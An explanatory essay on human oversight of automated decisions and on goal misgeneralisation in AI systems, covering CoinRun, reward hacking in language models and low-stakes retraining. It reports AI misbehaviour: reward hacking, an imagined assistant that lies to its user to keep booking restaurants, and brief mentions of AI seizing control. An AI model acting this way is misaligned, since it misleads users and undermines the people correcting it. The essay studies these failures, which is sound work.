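Better software does not necessarily make people better at catching its remaining mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people failed to catch mistakes more often with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who checks 500 suggestions in a row without finding a mistake has little reason to check the next one carefully. The total number of errors can still fall, because a more accurate system makes fewer mistakes.

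A large Swedish trial suggests that this can happen in practice. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. The AI scored each X-ray for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately made almost a third of the later suggestions wrong, so their experiment measures how people handle mistakes rather than how well they do overall with a good system.

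### When people ignore a machine that is right

The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew overruled the machine, as Petrov did, but with the opposite result. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The Navy's inquiry found that crew members reported the plane descending towards the ship while the system's data showed it climbing.

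Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is doubtful because the count may include many cadets who were already right and had nothing to change. The researchers say they counted only easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But they counted 516 trials for the cadets, and 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have received AI advice only about 520 times, including when it agreed with them.

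The evidence from radiology is firmer. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its predictions were based on the same X-ray they were reading. Giving them the patient's medical history did improve their diagnoses, probably because it contained information that the X-ray did not.

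If an army or hospital only warns its staff against trusting machines, they may accept fewer wrong recommendations but reject more correct ones. Reviewers need to know when the system tends to be wrong, which requires records of its past mistakes in conditions like their own.

### Insurers and the refusal of care

Similar questions have reached American courts through health insurance. When an insurer refuses to pay for care, patients may go without it, which can shorten the life of someone who is very ill. Since 2023, patients or their families have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna over software that they say replaced a doctor's judgment.

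The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, alleges that the insurer stopped paying for his care too early because of the program, and that the family then paid for the care until he died. UnitedHealth says the program only guides staff and that doctors make the coverage decisions.

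Ross and Herman (2023) reported in the health publication STAT that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length that the program predicted. For a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours. Staff with such a target may have the time, knowledge and formal authority to disagree with the program, but they risk their jobs if they do so often.

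The suit also alleges that the program is wrong 90 per cent of the time, because patients win about nine in ten of their appeals. That doesn't follow, because only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, according to the suit. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals, of which 180 succeed. The other 99,800 refusals might be mostly right, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, or mostly wrong, if people were too ill or too discouraged to appeal. A random sample of refusals, reviewed by doctors who hadn't seen the program's estimate, would show how often the refusals were wrong.

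In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach of contract claim proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that its clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the case may depend on whether they did, which the ruling did not settle.

Cigna used simpler software, which compared a patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments and passed mismatches to doctors to reject. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the software speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from getting care. Patients can still be left with the bill, and if the average is right,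 the doctors could not have read the files.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" for what is missing when a person merely rubber-stamps a machine's proposals. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define it more precisely, with two conditions, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

Their tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine. If a commander wants to spare civilians, the system's proposals should change when a barracks becomes a school.

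Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

By the officials' account, the process behind the Minab strike failed the tracking condition, because the school's walls and playground had no effect on the target list. It may also have failed the tracing condition. A planner who believes that Maven checks for old data doesn't understand the system, and perhaps nobody else in the chain understood both what Maven did and what the planners expected of it. Yet Cooper's statement that a human made the final decision would still be true.

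A system can also meet both conditions without anyone approving each action. An implanted defibrillator responds to the heart rhythm that the doctor cares about, and the doctor who sets it can understand its rules and answer for the settings. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, similarly argues that armies should place human judgment where people have time and full information, rather than require it during a fight at machine speed. This works better for a weapon guarding a ship at sea than for one searching a city, where the facts may change after people have made their judgment.

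The tracking condition doesn't specify how closely the system must respond, or to whose reasons. Suppose a commander is willing to kill 20 bystanders to reach one junior fighter, and the software finds him targets on those terms. The system responds perfectly to the commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that these aren't the relevant moral reasons, but then someone has to say which reasons are, and the argument returns to the ethics of war rather than control.

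### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the human operator nearest to the accident often takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public criticism fell on the pilots, although the autopilot had suddenly handed them a confusing situation that they had rarely practised.

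After the death in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, even though Uber's engineers had made the decisions that delayed the braking. The driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that usually needed no intervention.

An officer who approves targets in 20 seconds using the machine's own data has little control over the decision, but their name is on the approval. This is almost the reverse of the responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control to be blamed. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Arab News that AI will not change who is responsible for mistakes, but will obscure people's sense of responsibility, which could make them more willing to use force.

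## What a misgeneralised goal is and how it differs from an error

A misgeneralised goal can do harm even when all the system's information is correct. By contrast, the strike on the school in Minab apparently resulted from an outdated database entry, which would have misled even a perfectly designed system.

### The definition, step by step

Shah and colleagues start from the situation that the two ambulance rules illustrate, in which two learned functions score equally well in training and give different outputs later. That covers every kind of failure to generalise. To pick out a wrong goal, they add three conditions about the new situation:

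1. The system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. It counts as capable of a task if engineers could quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training a system from scratch.
2. Without any tuning, its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour does fit some other goal, because it performs well at a different task.

In one example, a program learns to book flights for Alice from her past choices. It scores each flight by multiplying the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night (1 or 0) by three weights, then adds the results. Alice's real preferences correspond to the weights −1, −5 and −3. The program learns the weights 1, −5 and 2, which reproduce every choice in its training examples but favour expensive flights at night.

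The table shows one of Alice's past choices and an invented later one. In each case the program books the flight with the highest score.

| Flight | Score by Alice's preferences | Score by the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past: price 7, no stops, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past: price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past: price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Later: price 4, no stops, day | −4 | 4 |
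| Later: price 9, no stops, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank the same past flight first, because Alice's dislike of stops outweighs everything else. When neither flight has a stop, the program books the one she would like less. It still meets the capability condition, since an engineer could repair it by changing two numbers. If Alice mainly cared about legroom and the program had no data on it, this would be a capability failure, because no choice of weights would help.

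### A narrower definition for reinforcement learning

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation only for agents trained with rewards. Under this definition, an agent misgeneralises if it still acts capably in a changed environment but earns little reward because it appears to maximise some other reward.

To define precisely when an agent appears to pursue a goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path: that it was pursuing a goal, or that it was following a fixed procedure without one. The agent has misgeneralised if it earns little reward and its path is more probable on the first explanation. They tested this on a small grid. When an agent walked reliably to the place where its target used to be, they calculated a 99.99 per cent probability that it was pursuing a goal. When an agent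 had memorised one route and got stuck after its starting point moved, the probability was 7 per cent. The method requires a list of possible goals in advance, and they say the calculation quickly becomes unworkable in large environments.

The two definitions can give different results because Langosco and colleagues do not require the agent to be capable of the intended task. Suppose an agent runs skilfully to the end of a game level but sees too poorly to pick out a coin anywhere. By Langosco and colleagues' definition it has misgeneralised its goal, while Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure. A more recent formal definition, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), also requires robust capability in the new situation, to exclude failures that are just a lack of skill.

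### The founding experiments

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

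The researchers then examined what the agent had learned. One part of the agent chose actions and another estimated how well the game was going. The estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running to the right in all 114 cases. The part that made estimates had learned to value the wall and the part that chose actions had learned to move right, so a single system need not have a single goal.

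Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin. The agent's score was nearly the same, so it had probably run into the coins it did collect by accident.

A wrong goal can also start out as a useful step towards the right one. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

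One of Shah and colleagues' examples is an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. In a simulated world, the agent earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost points for mistakes. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its input included the points it was losing.

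When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and scored roughly zero. Skilfully following the bad partner had given it a large negative score. The main reason to treat misgeneralised goals separately from ordinary errors is that a system that still works well can do more damage than one that breaks down.

The damage can also be permanent. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back more slowly when few were left. The agent kept learning throughout. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always raised its score. Once it was skilled, it usually cleared every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. In versions where trees could not regrow once the grid was bare, the loss was permanent.

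### What more varied training does

In CoinRun, agents became much more likely to go for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. In their game with monsters and shields, training on rounds of 100 steps instead of 25 was also enough for agents to learn the intended goal.

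The variety has to be of the right kind, though. CoinRun generates a new layout for every level, so the original agent had trained on a wide range of walls, gaps and enemies, but never with the coin in a different place.

It is hard to predict which feature of its training an agent will rely on. Langosco and colleagues trained one to reach a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to matter more than colour in 108 maze agents, each trained to seek one or two objects with a particular colour and shape.

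Brown and Young also tested whether the agents' choices were consistent, using 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to give every object a single score, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. About 90 per cent of the predictions were right. Nothing in the training had rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so this supports describing the behaviour as goal-directed rather than erratic. Agents that had learned to seek one object and then another also kept some of their preference for features of the first.

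An agent may score low because it has a wrong goal or because it lacks skill. To tell these apart, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks how well agents do on levels where the right and wrong goals call for the same behaviour, and how well they do when judged by the wrong goal. In its version of the keys-and-chests game, no test level has more than three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is collecting too many.

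### Tests on language models

In 2022 Shah and colleagues reported a mild case in Gopher, a large language model. They showed it ten examples in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown letters and then worked out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it often replied "What's 6?" before answering.

A much closer parallel to CoinRun appeared in August 2026. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on 1,266 multiple-choice questions made from school maths problems. The models were rewarded only for correct answers, but the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward either by doing the maths or by always choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled, and compared them with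 models that had trained on shuffled answers.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, got 67 per cent of the test questions right after training with the correct answer in shuffled positions. After training with the correct answer always at A, it chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent right, about the same as guessing. Larger Qwen models mostly kept doing the maths, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not, so size alone did not prevent the failure.

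Some models worked out the right answer in writing and then chose A anyway. This shows that they had kept the skill, as the capability condition requires. It is less clear how often this happened. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a search of the written reasoning found the correct number in 19 per cent of all answers, while using another language model as a judge gave a figure of 66 per cent.

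The habit of choosing A spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from fields such as biology and logic, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 per cent after training on shuffled answers. The researchers also gave it a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It picked the harmful act 84 per cent of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. They tested only one prompt, but swapping the options shows that the position mattered, not the content.

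More training on shuffled answers corrected the problem better in maths than in other subjects. In two of three runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84 per cent of the general questions. A developer who tested only maths after this training could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

It is debatable whether this is goal misgeneralisation in the full sense. Shah and colleagues chose examples in which the system does well at a non-trivial task, such as finding its way past obstacles. Choosing A takes no skill, so it is closer to a bad habit than to a competently pursued goal.

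Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a failure into a model. They trained it to answer half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. They then rewarded correct answers only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero.

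They also analysed a simplified mathematical version, which helps to explain how training can favour one of two goals that earn the same reward. Let w₁ and w₂ be the chances that the model follows policy 1 or policy 2, and suppose both policies earn the highest possible average reward, r. Let R be the model's average reward over all the policies it might follow. Each chance depends on its own adjustable number, and training widens the gap between the two numbers at the rate (w₁ − w₂)(r − R). While the model still sometimes follows a worse policy, r is greater than R. So if policy 1 was more likely at the start, its lead over policy 2 grows, even though both earn the same reward.

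Barzdukas and colleagues say they do not expect their examples to resemble natural failures closely. Their experiment shows that if a model already contains a policy that fails outside the training conditions, reinforcement learning can bring it out. It doesn't show how often ordinary training gives a model such a policy.

### Four possible causes of a harmful act

When an AI system does something harmful, four questions help to separate the possible causes:

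1. Did the people who put the system to work want it to act this way? If so, the system was used as they intended.
2. If not, could it have done what they wanted in that situation, perhaps after a little tuning? If it couldn't, this is a capability failure.
3. If it could, would the training score have rated the harmful act highly? If so, the goal was misspecified. Langosco and colleagues draw the line in the same place, since a system with a misspecified reward earns a high reward by behaving badly, while a system with a misgeneralised goal earns a low one.
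4. If the score would have been low, does the system competently bring about some other result across varied situations? If so, it has a misgeneralised goal.

Suppose Rivertown has let its program dispatch ambulances after all. The program sends the only free ambulance to a person nearby with a sprained ankle while someone further away is having a heart attack. Investigators would need to find the cause before choosing a remedy.

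| What investigators find | Cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The council ordered short drives to save fuel | Used as intended | A different order |
| The program cannot understand callers on a bad line | Capability failure | Better speech recognition |
| The town scored the program on average arrival time | Misspecified goal | A different score |
| The score was right, but in training the sickest callers always lived next door | Misgeneralised goal | Training calls from all over town |

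Misspecified goals have already done harm in real use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) cites a health screening program that was trained to predict the cost of patients' care and did so accurately. Because less money is spent on Black patients, who have unequal access to care, the program rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

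Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, by what would reduce them. Misspecified and misgeneralised goals would both count as misalignment. The paper describes severe harm from mistakes as much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because standard engineering practices such as testing work well when there is no adversary.

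### The drone, the car and the pneumonia model

The operators of the drone in Zaporizhzhia sent it to attack a filling station, so the attack itself was intended. If the later account of the crash is right, hitting a building on the way was a capability failure. If the software had a misgeneralised goal, it might instead steer skilfully towards any white cylinder because every white cylinder in its virtual training was a propane tank. Nobody has published evidence of this, and one crash could not provide it.

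The software in the Uber car that hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe could not track where a pedestrian away from a crosswalk was heading, which was a capability failure. The car's one-second delay before emergency braking is harder to classify. Engineers programmed it, so no training score or learned goal was involved. It most resembles a misspecified goal, because the car correctly followed bad instructions.

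The pneumonia model was never used to decide anyone's treatment, but it is the most instructive of the three. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

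The pattern in the records was real. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the people who most needed to be admitted. A neural network was the most accurate of the programs, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't see what else it might have learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on similar records and found the asthma pattern again, and experts could remove it because they could see it.

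Judging by the four questions, this case fits a misspecified goal best. Training rewarded the program for predicting who died after the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would be in danger without it. The program would have learned the same rule even with unlimited records from the same hospitals.

There is still a case for calling it a misgeneralised goal. If a hospital had used the rule, more asthma patients would have died at home, and the program's predictions would then have been wrong by the same score. Whether the label fits depends on whether the score is applied to the old records or to patients whose treatment the program has changed.

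### When the test gives no answer

When nobody knows exactly what the training rewarded, it can be hard to tell a misgeneralised goal from a misspecified one. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings, once gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If the raters had seen only harmless requests, the model may have learned to be informative and carried this over to harmful ones, which would be a misgeneralised goal. But OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so some may have rewarded such answers, which would make the goal misspecified. One of the model's developers told Shah and colleagues that the ratings of such answers were probably quite inconsistent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both faults, if its developers specify the goal imperfectly and it then generalises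 badly.

It is hardest to judge whether a program is acting competently when all it does is label things. One program that examined photographs of skin marks was more likely to call a mark malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, probably because doctors tend to measure the marks that worry them. Shah and colleagues suggest that such a program can be seen as competently detecting rulers, but the same outputs also fit Hadshar's description of it as simply failing to detect cancer.

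"Quickly tuned" has no agreed limit either. A model that engineers could correct in an afternoon clearly had the skill already, but this is less clear if the correction took a month and thousands of new examples. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

The biggest obstacle to identifying a misgeneralised goal after a fatal accident may be that a goal only becomes visible across many situations. Investigators who have the software can rerun it and change the pedestrian, the weather or the target. If they have only wreckage and one flight path, they usually can't tell a wrong goal from a single bad output.

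### Has a misgeneralised goal harmed anyone?

Hadshar, then a researcher at AI Impacts, reviewed the literature, interviewed six AI researchers and compiled a database of examples. She found no evidence of real-world harm from goal misgeneralisation. Every example she found came from a demonstration rather than a system in use, and in some the difference between training and test was very crude.

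Hadshar also argued that nobody could yet show conclusively that a system had learned a wrong goal. Researchers could observe what it did but not its inner workings, so it might have been following a simple rule of thumb that looked like a goal. This objection is weaker if "goal" means only what a system's behaviour consistently brings about. Hadshar acknowledged that the distinction between a rule of thumb and a goal may not matter for sufficiently capable systems. It still matters for predicting what a system will do, because a rule of thumb may fail in a new situation, while a system with a goal may find another way to reach it.

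Her finding has at least two explanations, and she does not choose between them. Goal misgeneralisation may never become harmful in AI systems, or it may do so only once they pursue goals more consistently than the systems of 2023 did. She adds that companies are unlikely to deploy a system whose wrong goal makes it visibly bad at its job. But they could still deploy one whose wrong goal affects its behaviour only in rare situations, and few accident investigations look for such a goal.

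Later work has not clearly identified a harmful case outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still explains goal misgeneralisation with the coin game, but this is only weak evidence that no harmful case has turned up, because an explanation needs a clear example more than a recent one. The language-model experiments of 2026 are also demonstrations. AI agents did break into other organisations' computers outside the laboratory that year, but a wrong goal is only one possible cause of those incidents.

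## When a wrong goal causes serious harm in a delegated role

Although nobody has clearly shown that a misgeneralised goal hurt anyone outside a laboratory, it is possible to say what it would take. For a system in a role that people have given it, the argument for serious harm has five premises:

1. The system has authority over grave outcomes.
2. It meets conditions that were absent from its training.
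3. It has learned a goal that, under those conditions, calls for different actions from the intended one.
4. It stays competent.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

Suppose a hospital lets a model rank emergency patients by urgency, and doctors see them in that order. In the model's training records, the patients in greatest danger were nearly always in visible distress, so it learned to rank by distress. A new illness then arrives that leaves people calm while their blood oxygen falls. The model receives the oxygen readings, and engineers could quickly retune it to use them properly, so it has the skill to rank these patients correctly. But because it ranks by distress, it puts them last, and some die waiting.

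If any one of the premises were false, these deaths would not happen.

| Premise that fails | What happens instead |
|---|---|
| Authority | A nurse examines everyone on arrival and treats the ranking as one opinion |
| New conditions | The illness never reaches the hospital |
| Diverging goal | The model learned to rank by danger, so it puts these patients first |
| Competence | The model produces obvious nonsense, and staff go back to ranking by hand |
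| Nobody stops it | A doctor notices the first calm patient with low oxygen and switches the model off |

The five premises are linked, because people give more authority to a competent system and check it less, so competence makes two of the other premises more likely. Sceptics can still fairly say that five premises are a lot. If they were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, all five would hold only about 3 per cent of the time. But small risks add up across many systems, and if 1,000 systems each carried a 3 per cent risk, about 30 of them would do serious harm.

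### How well the premises hold up

Some AI systems already have the authority to act without a person's approval. Driverless cars brake and steer on their own, and the software in Utah's pilot can renew some prescriptions. In military targeting, a person usually approves each strike, but a hurried approval may make little difference.

A system that works in the open world for years will almost certainly meet new conditions. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world never vary during training, such as the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries. Developers can't add variety in a feature that they don't recognise as one. New conditions are less likely for a narrow device such as an implanted defibrillator, since the dangerous heart rhythms of 2026 are much like those of 1980.

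A system may keep pursuing the wrong goal even when it knows that circumstances have changed. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. The intended goal was to arrange meetings wherever she prefers, but the assistant may have learned to book restaurants. In their dialogue, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant understands what she wants and uses that understanding to talk her out of it, reminding her how much she has missed the curry and then telling her falsely that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

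The premise about a diverging goal has the least evidence. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that must hold for a system to learn such a goal. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a proxy, meaning a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. They consider both conditions easy to meet in real problems. Even then, the system might learn the intended goal. They expect proxies to be easier to learn in many cases, because a proxy can be simpler or give more frequent feedback. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love.

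Experiments don't establish how strong this tendency is. A little variety in training largely corrected the CoinRun agent, but a maze agent needed much more. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the area where the cheese could be, and it kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are little guide to how often it occurs. They suggest measuring what fraction of the features held fixed in training lead to a wrong goal when changed. Without such a figure for the systems people rely on, any probability for this premise is mostly guesswork.

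### Competence can make the harm worse

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that has lost its abilities poses only the risk of accidents. In one small example, an agent skilfully followed a bad partner and scored worse than it would have by moving at random.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank ten waiting patients, and the one who looks calmest is dying. A broken model that orders patients at random would put that person last one time in ten, while a model that competently ranks them by distress would do so every time.

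Accidents can also cause serious harm when a system has a lethal role. The Uber car in Tempe and the Patriot system in Iraq both misidentified what their sensors had detected, and people died. The best-documented deaths so far involved such errors, old data, or bad human choices, so anyone trying to prevent more deaths has good reason to start with those causes.

How much harm a system does when it breaks down depends on whether doing nothing is safe. If a drone fails to find a target, it flies past and the people below are better off. But a defibrillator that fails to recognise a fatal rhythm lets the patient die, and a car that freezes on a railway crossing may kill everyone in it.

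### What makes a setting low-stakes

Whether people stop a system in time depends on how much harm it can do before they correct it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses this idea to define a low-stakes setting as one in which we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care instead about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

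His formal version uses these quantities:

- T is the total number of decisions.
- U_t(y) is the value people can expect overall if they make the system give output y at decision t and it acts as intended ever after.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′) for any two outputs y and y′. It is the most that a single bad decision can cost if everything afterwards goes right.
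- k is the delay in learning. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k, so k is roughly the number of decisions it makes before retraining catches up.

The low-stakes goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to at most a fixed multiple of ρk√T, written O(ρk√T).

The square root makes this goal attractive. Suppose ρk and the fixed multiple are both 1. The total loss is then at most 100 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision. Over a million decisions it is at most 1,000, or 0.001 per decision. The total keeps growing, but the average loss shrinks towards zero because the system keeps learning from the decisions it faces.

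The bound is on the total loss, which is the sum of U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t) over all T decisions, where y*_t is what a system acting as intended would output at decision t. Each term is at most ρ, so a system that never learned could lose as much as ρT. If the training problem is convex, a standard result about learning from a stream of decisions reduces the growth from T to √T. Convex means roughly that the error is shaped like a single bowl, so every step downhill leads towards the best setting.

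Neural networks do not have this shape. Christiano has not proved a similar bound for them, but he thinks one is reasonable to expect as long as training can find a well-behaved model about as easily as a badly behaved one. The argument also assumes that the training score reflects real harm, and that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own retraining or seize control from people.

If these assumptions hold, a misgeneralised goal is a temporary problem. The system does badly under the new conditions for a while, until they become part of the training data and retraining corrects it. Developers then only have to make sure their score is right. Christiano adds that a low-stakes world can still go badly wrong through thousands of small steps that people don't understand well enough to score.

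### The triage model in numbers

Suppose the hospital's model ranks 2,000 patients a day. The new illness affects 3 per cent of them, or 60 people, and one in ten of those dies because the model ranked them too low. At 6 deaths a day, 120 people die if the hospital takes 20 days to discover the problem, compared with 12 if it takes two days.

In Christiano's terms, ρ is 0.1 deaths, since a bad ranking raises a patient's risk of dying by at most 10 percentage points. Over 20 days, k is 40,000 decisions, so the maximum harm, ρk, is 4,000 deaths. The model would cause that many only if every patient had the illness. The hospital can do little to lower ρ, but it can cut k by looking for mistakes sooner.

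"Low-stakes" is an odd term for a setting where mistakes kill people. Retraining protects later patients but does nothing for the 12 or 120 who have already died. Whether the setting counts as low-stakes therefore depends on how many deaths people would accept while the system learns, and many would accept none.

Twenty days is a plausible delay if the hospital watches only its total number of deaths. Suppose there are normally 20 deaths a day among these patients. That number would vary by four or five by chance, so six extra deaths would not look alarming on any one day. After five days there would be 30 more deaths than the expected 100, which is three times the normal variation for that period. It would be better to count deaths among patients the model ranked low separately. If there is usually one a week in that group, six in a day would stand out immediately.

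A broken model could kill more people per day than this one but far fewer in total. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 patients need urgent care, and a faulty update makes the model rank everyone at random. About 100 of the 200 would land in the bottom half of the list, and if one in ten of those died, 10 people would die each day. But staff would see people with heart attacks ranked below people with sprained wrists, and would probably switch the model off by midday, after about 5 deaths. The model with the wrong goal kills more people in total because it ranks 97 per cent of patients sensibly, so staff have no reason to check it.

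### When one decision is final

Suppose a state lets a model decide whether to launch nuclear missiles when its sensors report an attack. There may only be one such decision. When T is 1, its square root is also 1, so the square root doesn't help, and ρ could be many millions of lives. If the developers survived, they could retrain the model, but it would have no later decisions to make.

Average performance also stops being a useful measure when one error can do enormous harm. A dispatch program that handles 999 calls out of 1,000 correctly is excellent, but a launch system that responded correctly to 999 alarms and started a war on the thousandth would be a catastrophe, despite its perfect record until then.

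The system's developers would have to get its goal right in advance for a situation that no training record contains, where a training score is least useful for telling a right goal from a wrong one. Safety then depends mainly on withholding authority from the system, or on someone like Stanislav Petrov having the time and nerve to disbelieve its output.

Many ordinary decisions can together do irreversible harm if they come too fast for anyone to review. If software with a wrong goal had chosen on its own what the United States attacked on the first day of the war with Iran, it could have directed more than 1,000 attacks before investigators examined the first strike site. Retraining it the next week would have been too late for the people it had targeted.

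### Models that fail together

If 50 hospitals of the same size use the same triage model, the 6 deaths a day become 300, and a 20-day delay leads to 6,000 deaths. k is 50 times larger because the model makes 50 times as many decisions before anyone corrects it, even though the model itself is no worse.

Sharing one model across 50 hospitals makes the worst case much more likely, but does not necessarily raise the average number of deaths. Suppose any model has a 10 per cent chance of the fault. One shared model then carries a 10 per cent chance of 6,000 deaths, an average of 600. With 50 independent models, five hospitals on average have the fault and lose 120 patients each, which is also 600. But the chance that all 50 independent models fail together is practically zero, and patients from a failing hospital can be sent to one that works, which is impossible when every hospital fails in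 the same way.

Sharing can also make a fault easier to find. On the earlier figures, the 50 hospitals would normally have a combined total of about 1,000 deaths a day, varying by around 32. An extra 300 deaths would be unmistakable on the first day, provided somebody adds up the numbers. One correction then reaches every hospital at once.

Buying from different companies helps less than it seems to if all the models learned from similar records. The new illness is missing from everyone's data, so models with nothing else in common may all learn to rank by distress. Shah and colleagues describe how such failures could spread in a world with many powerful AI systems. A change in some previously fixed feature could cause a few systems to fail, and their failures could change the world further, pushing other systems outside the conditions they were trained on. This scenario is speculative, and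 the paper gives no estimate of its likelihood.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco and led to a mild real case of systems failing together. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that they created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

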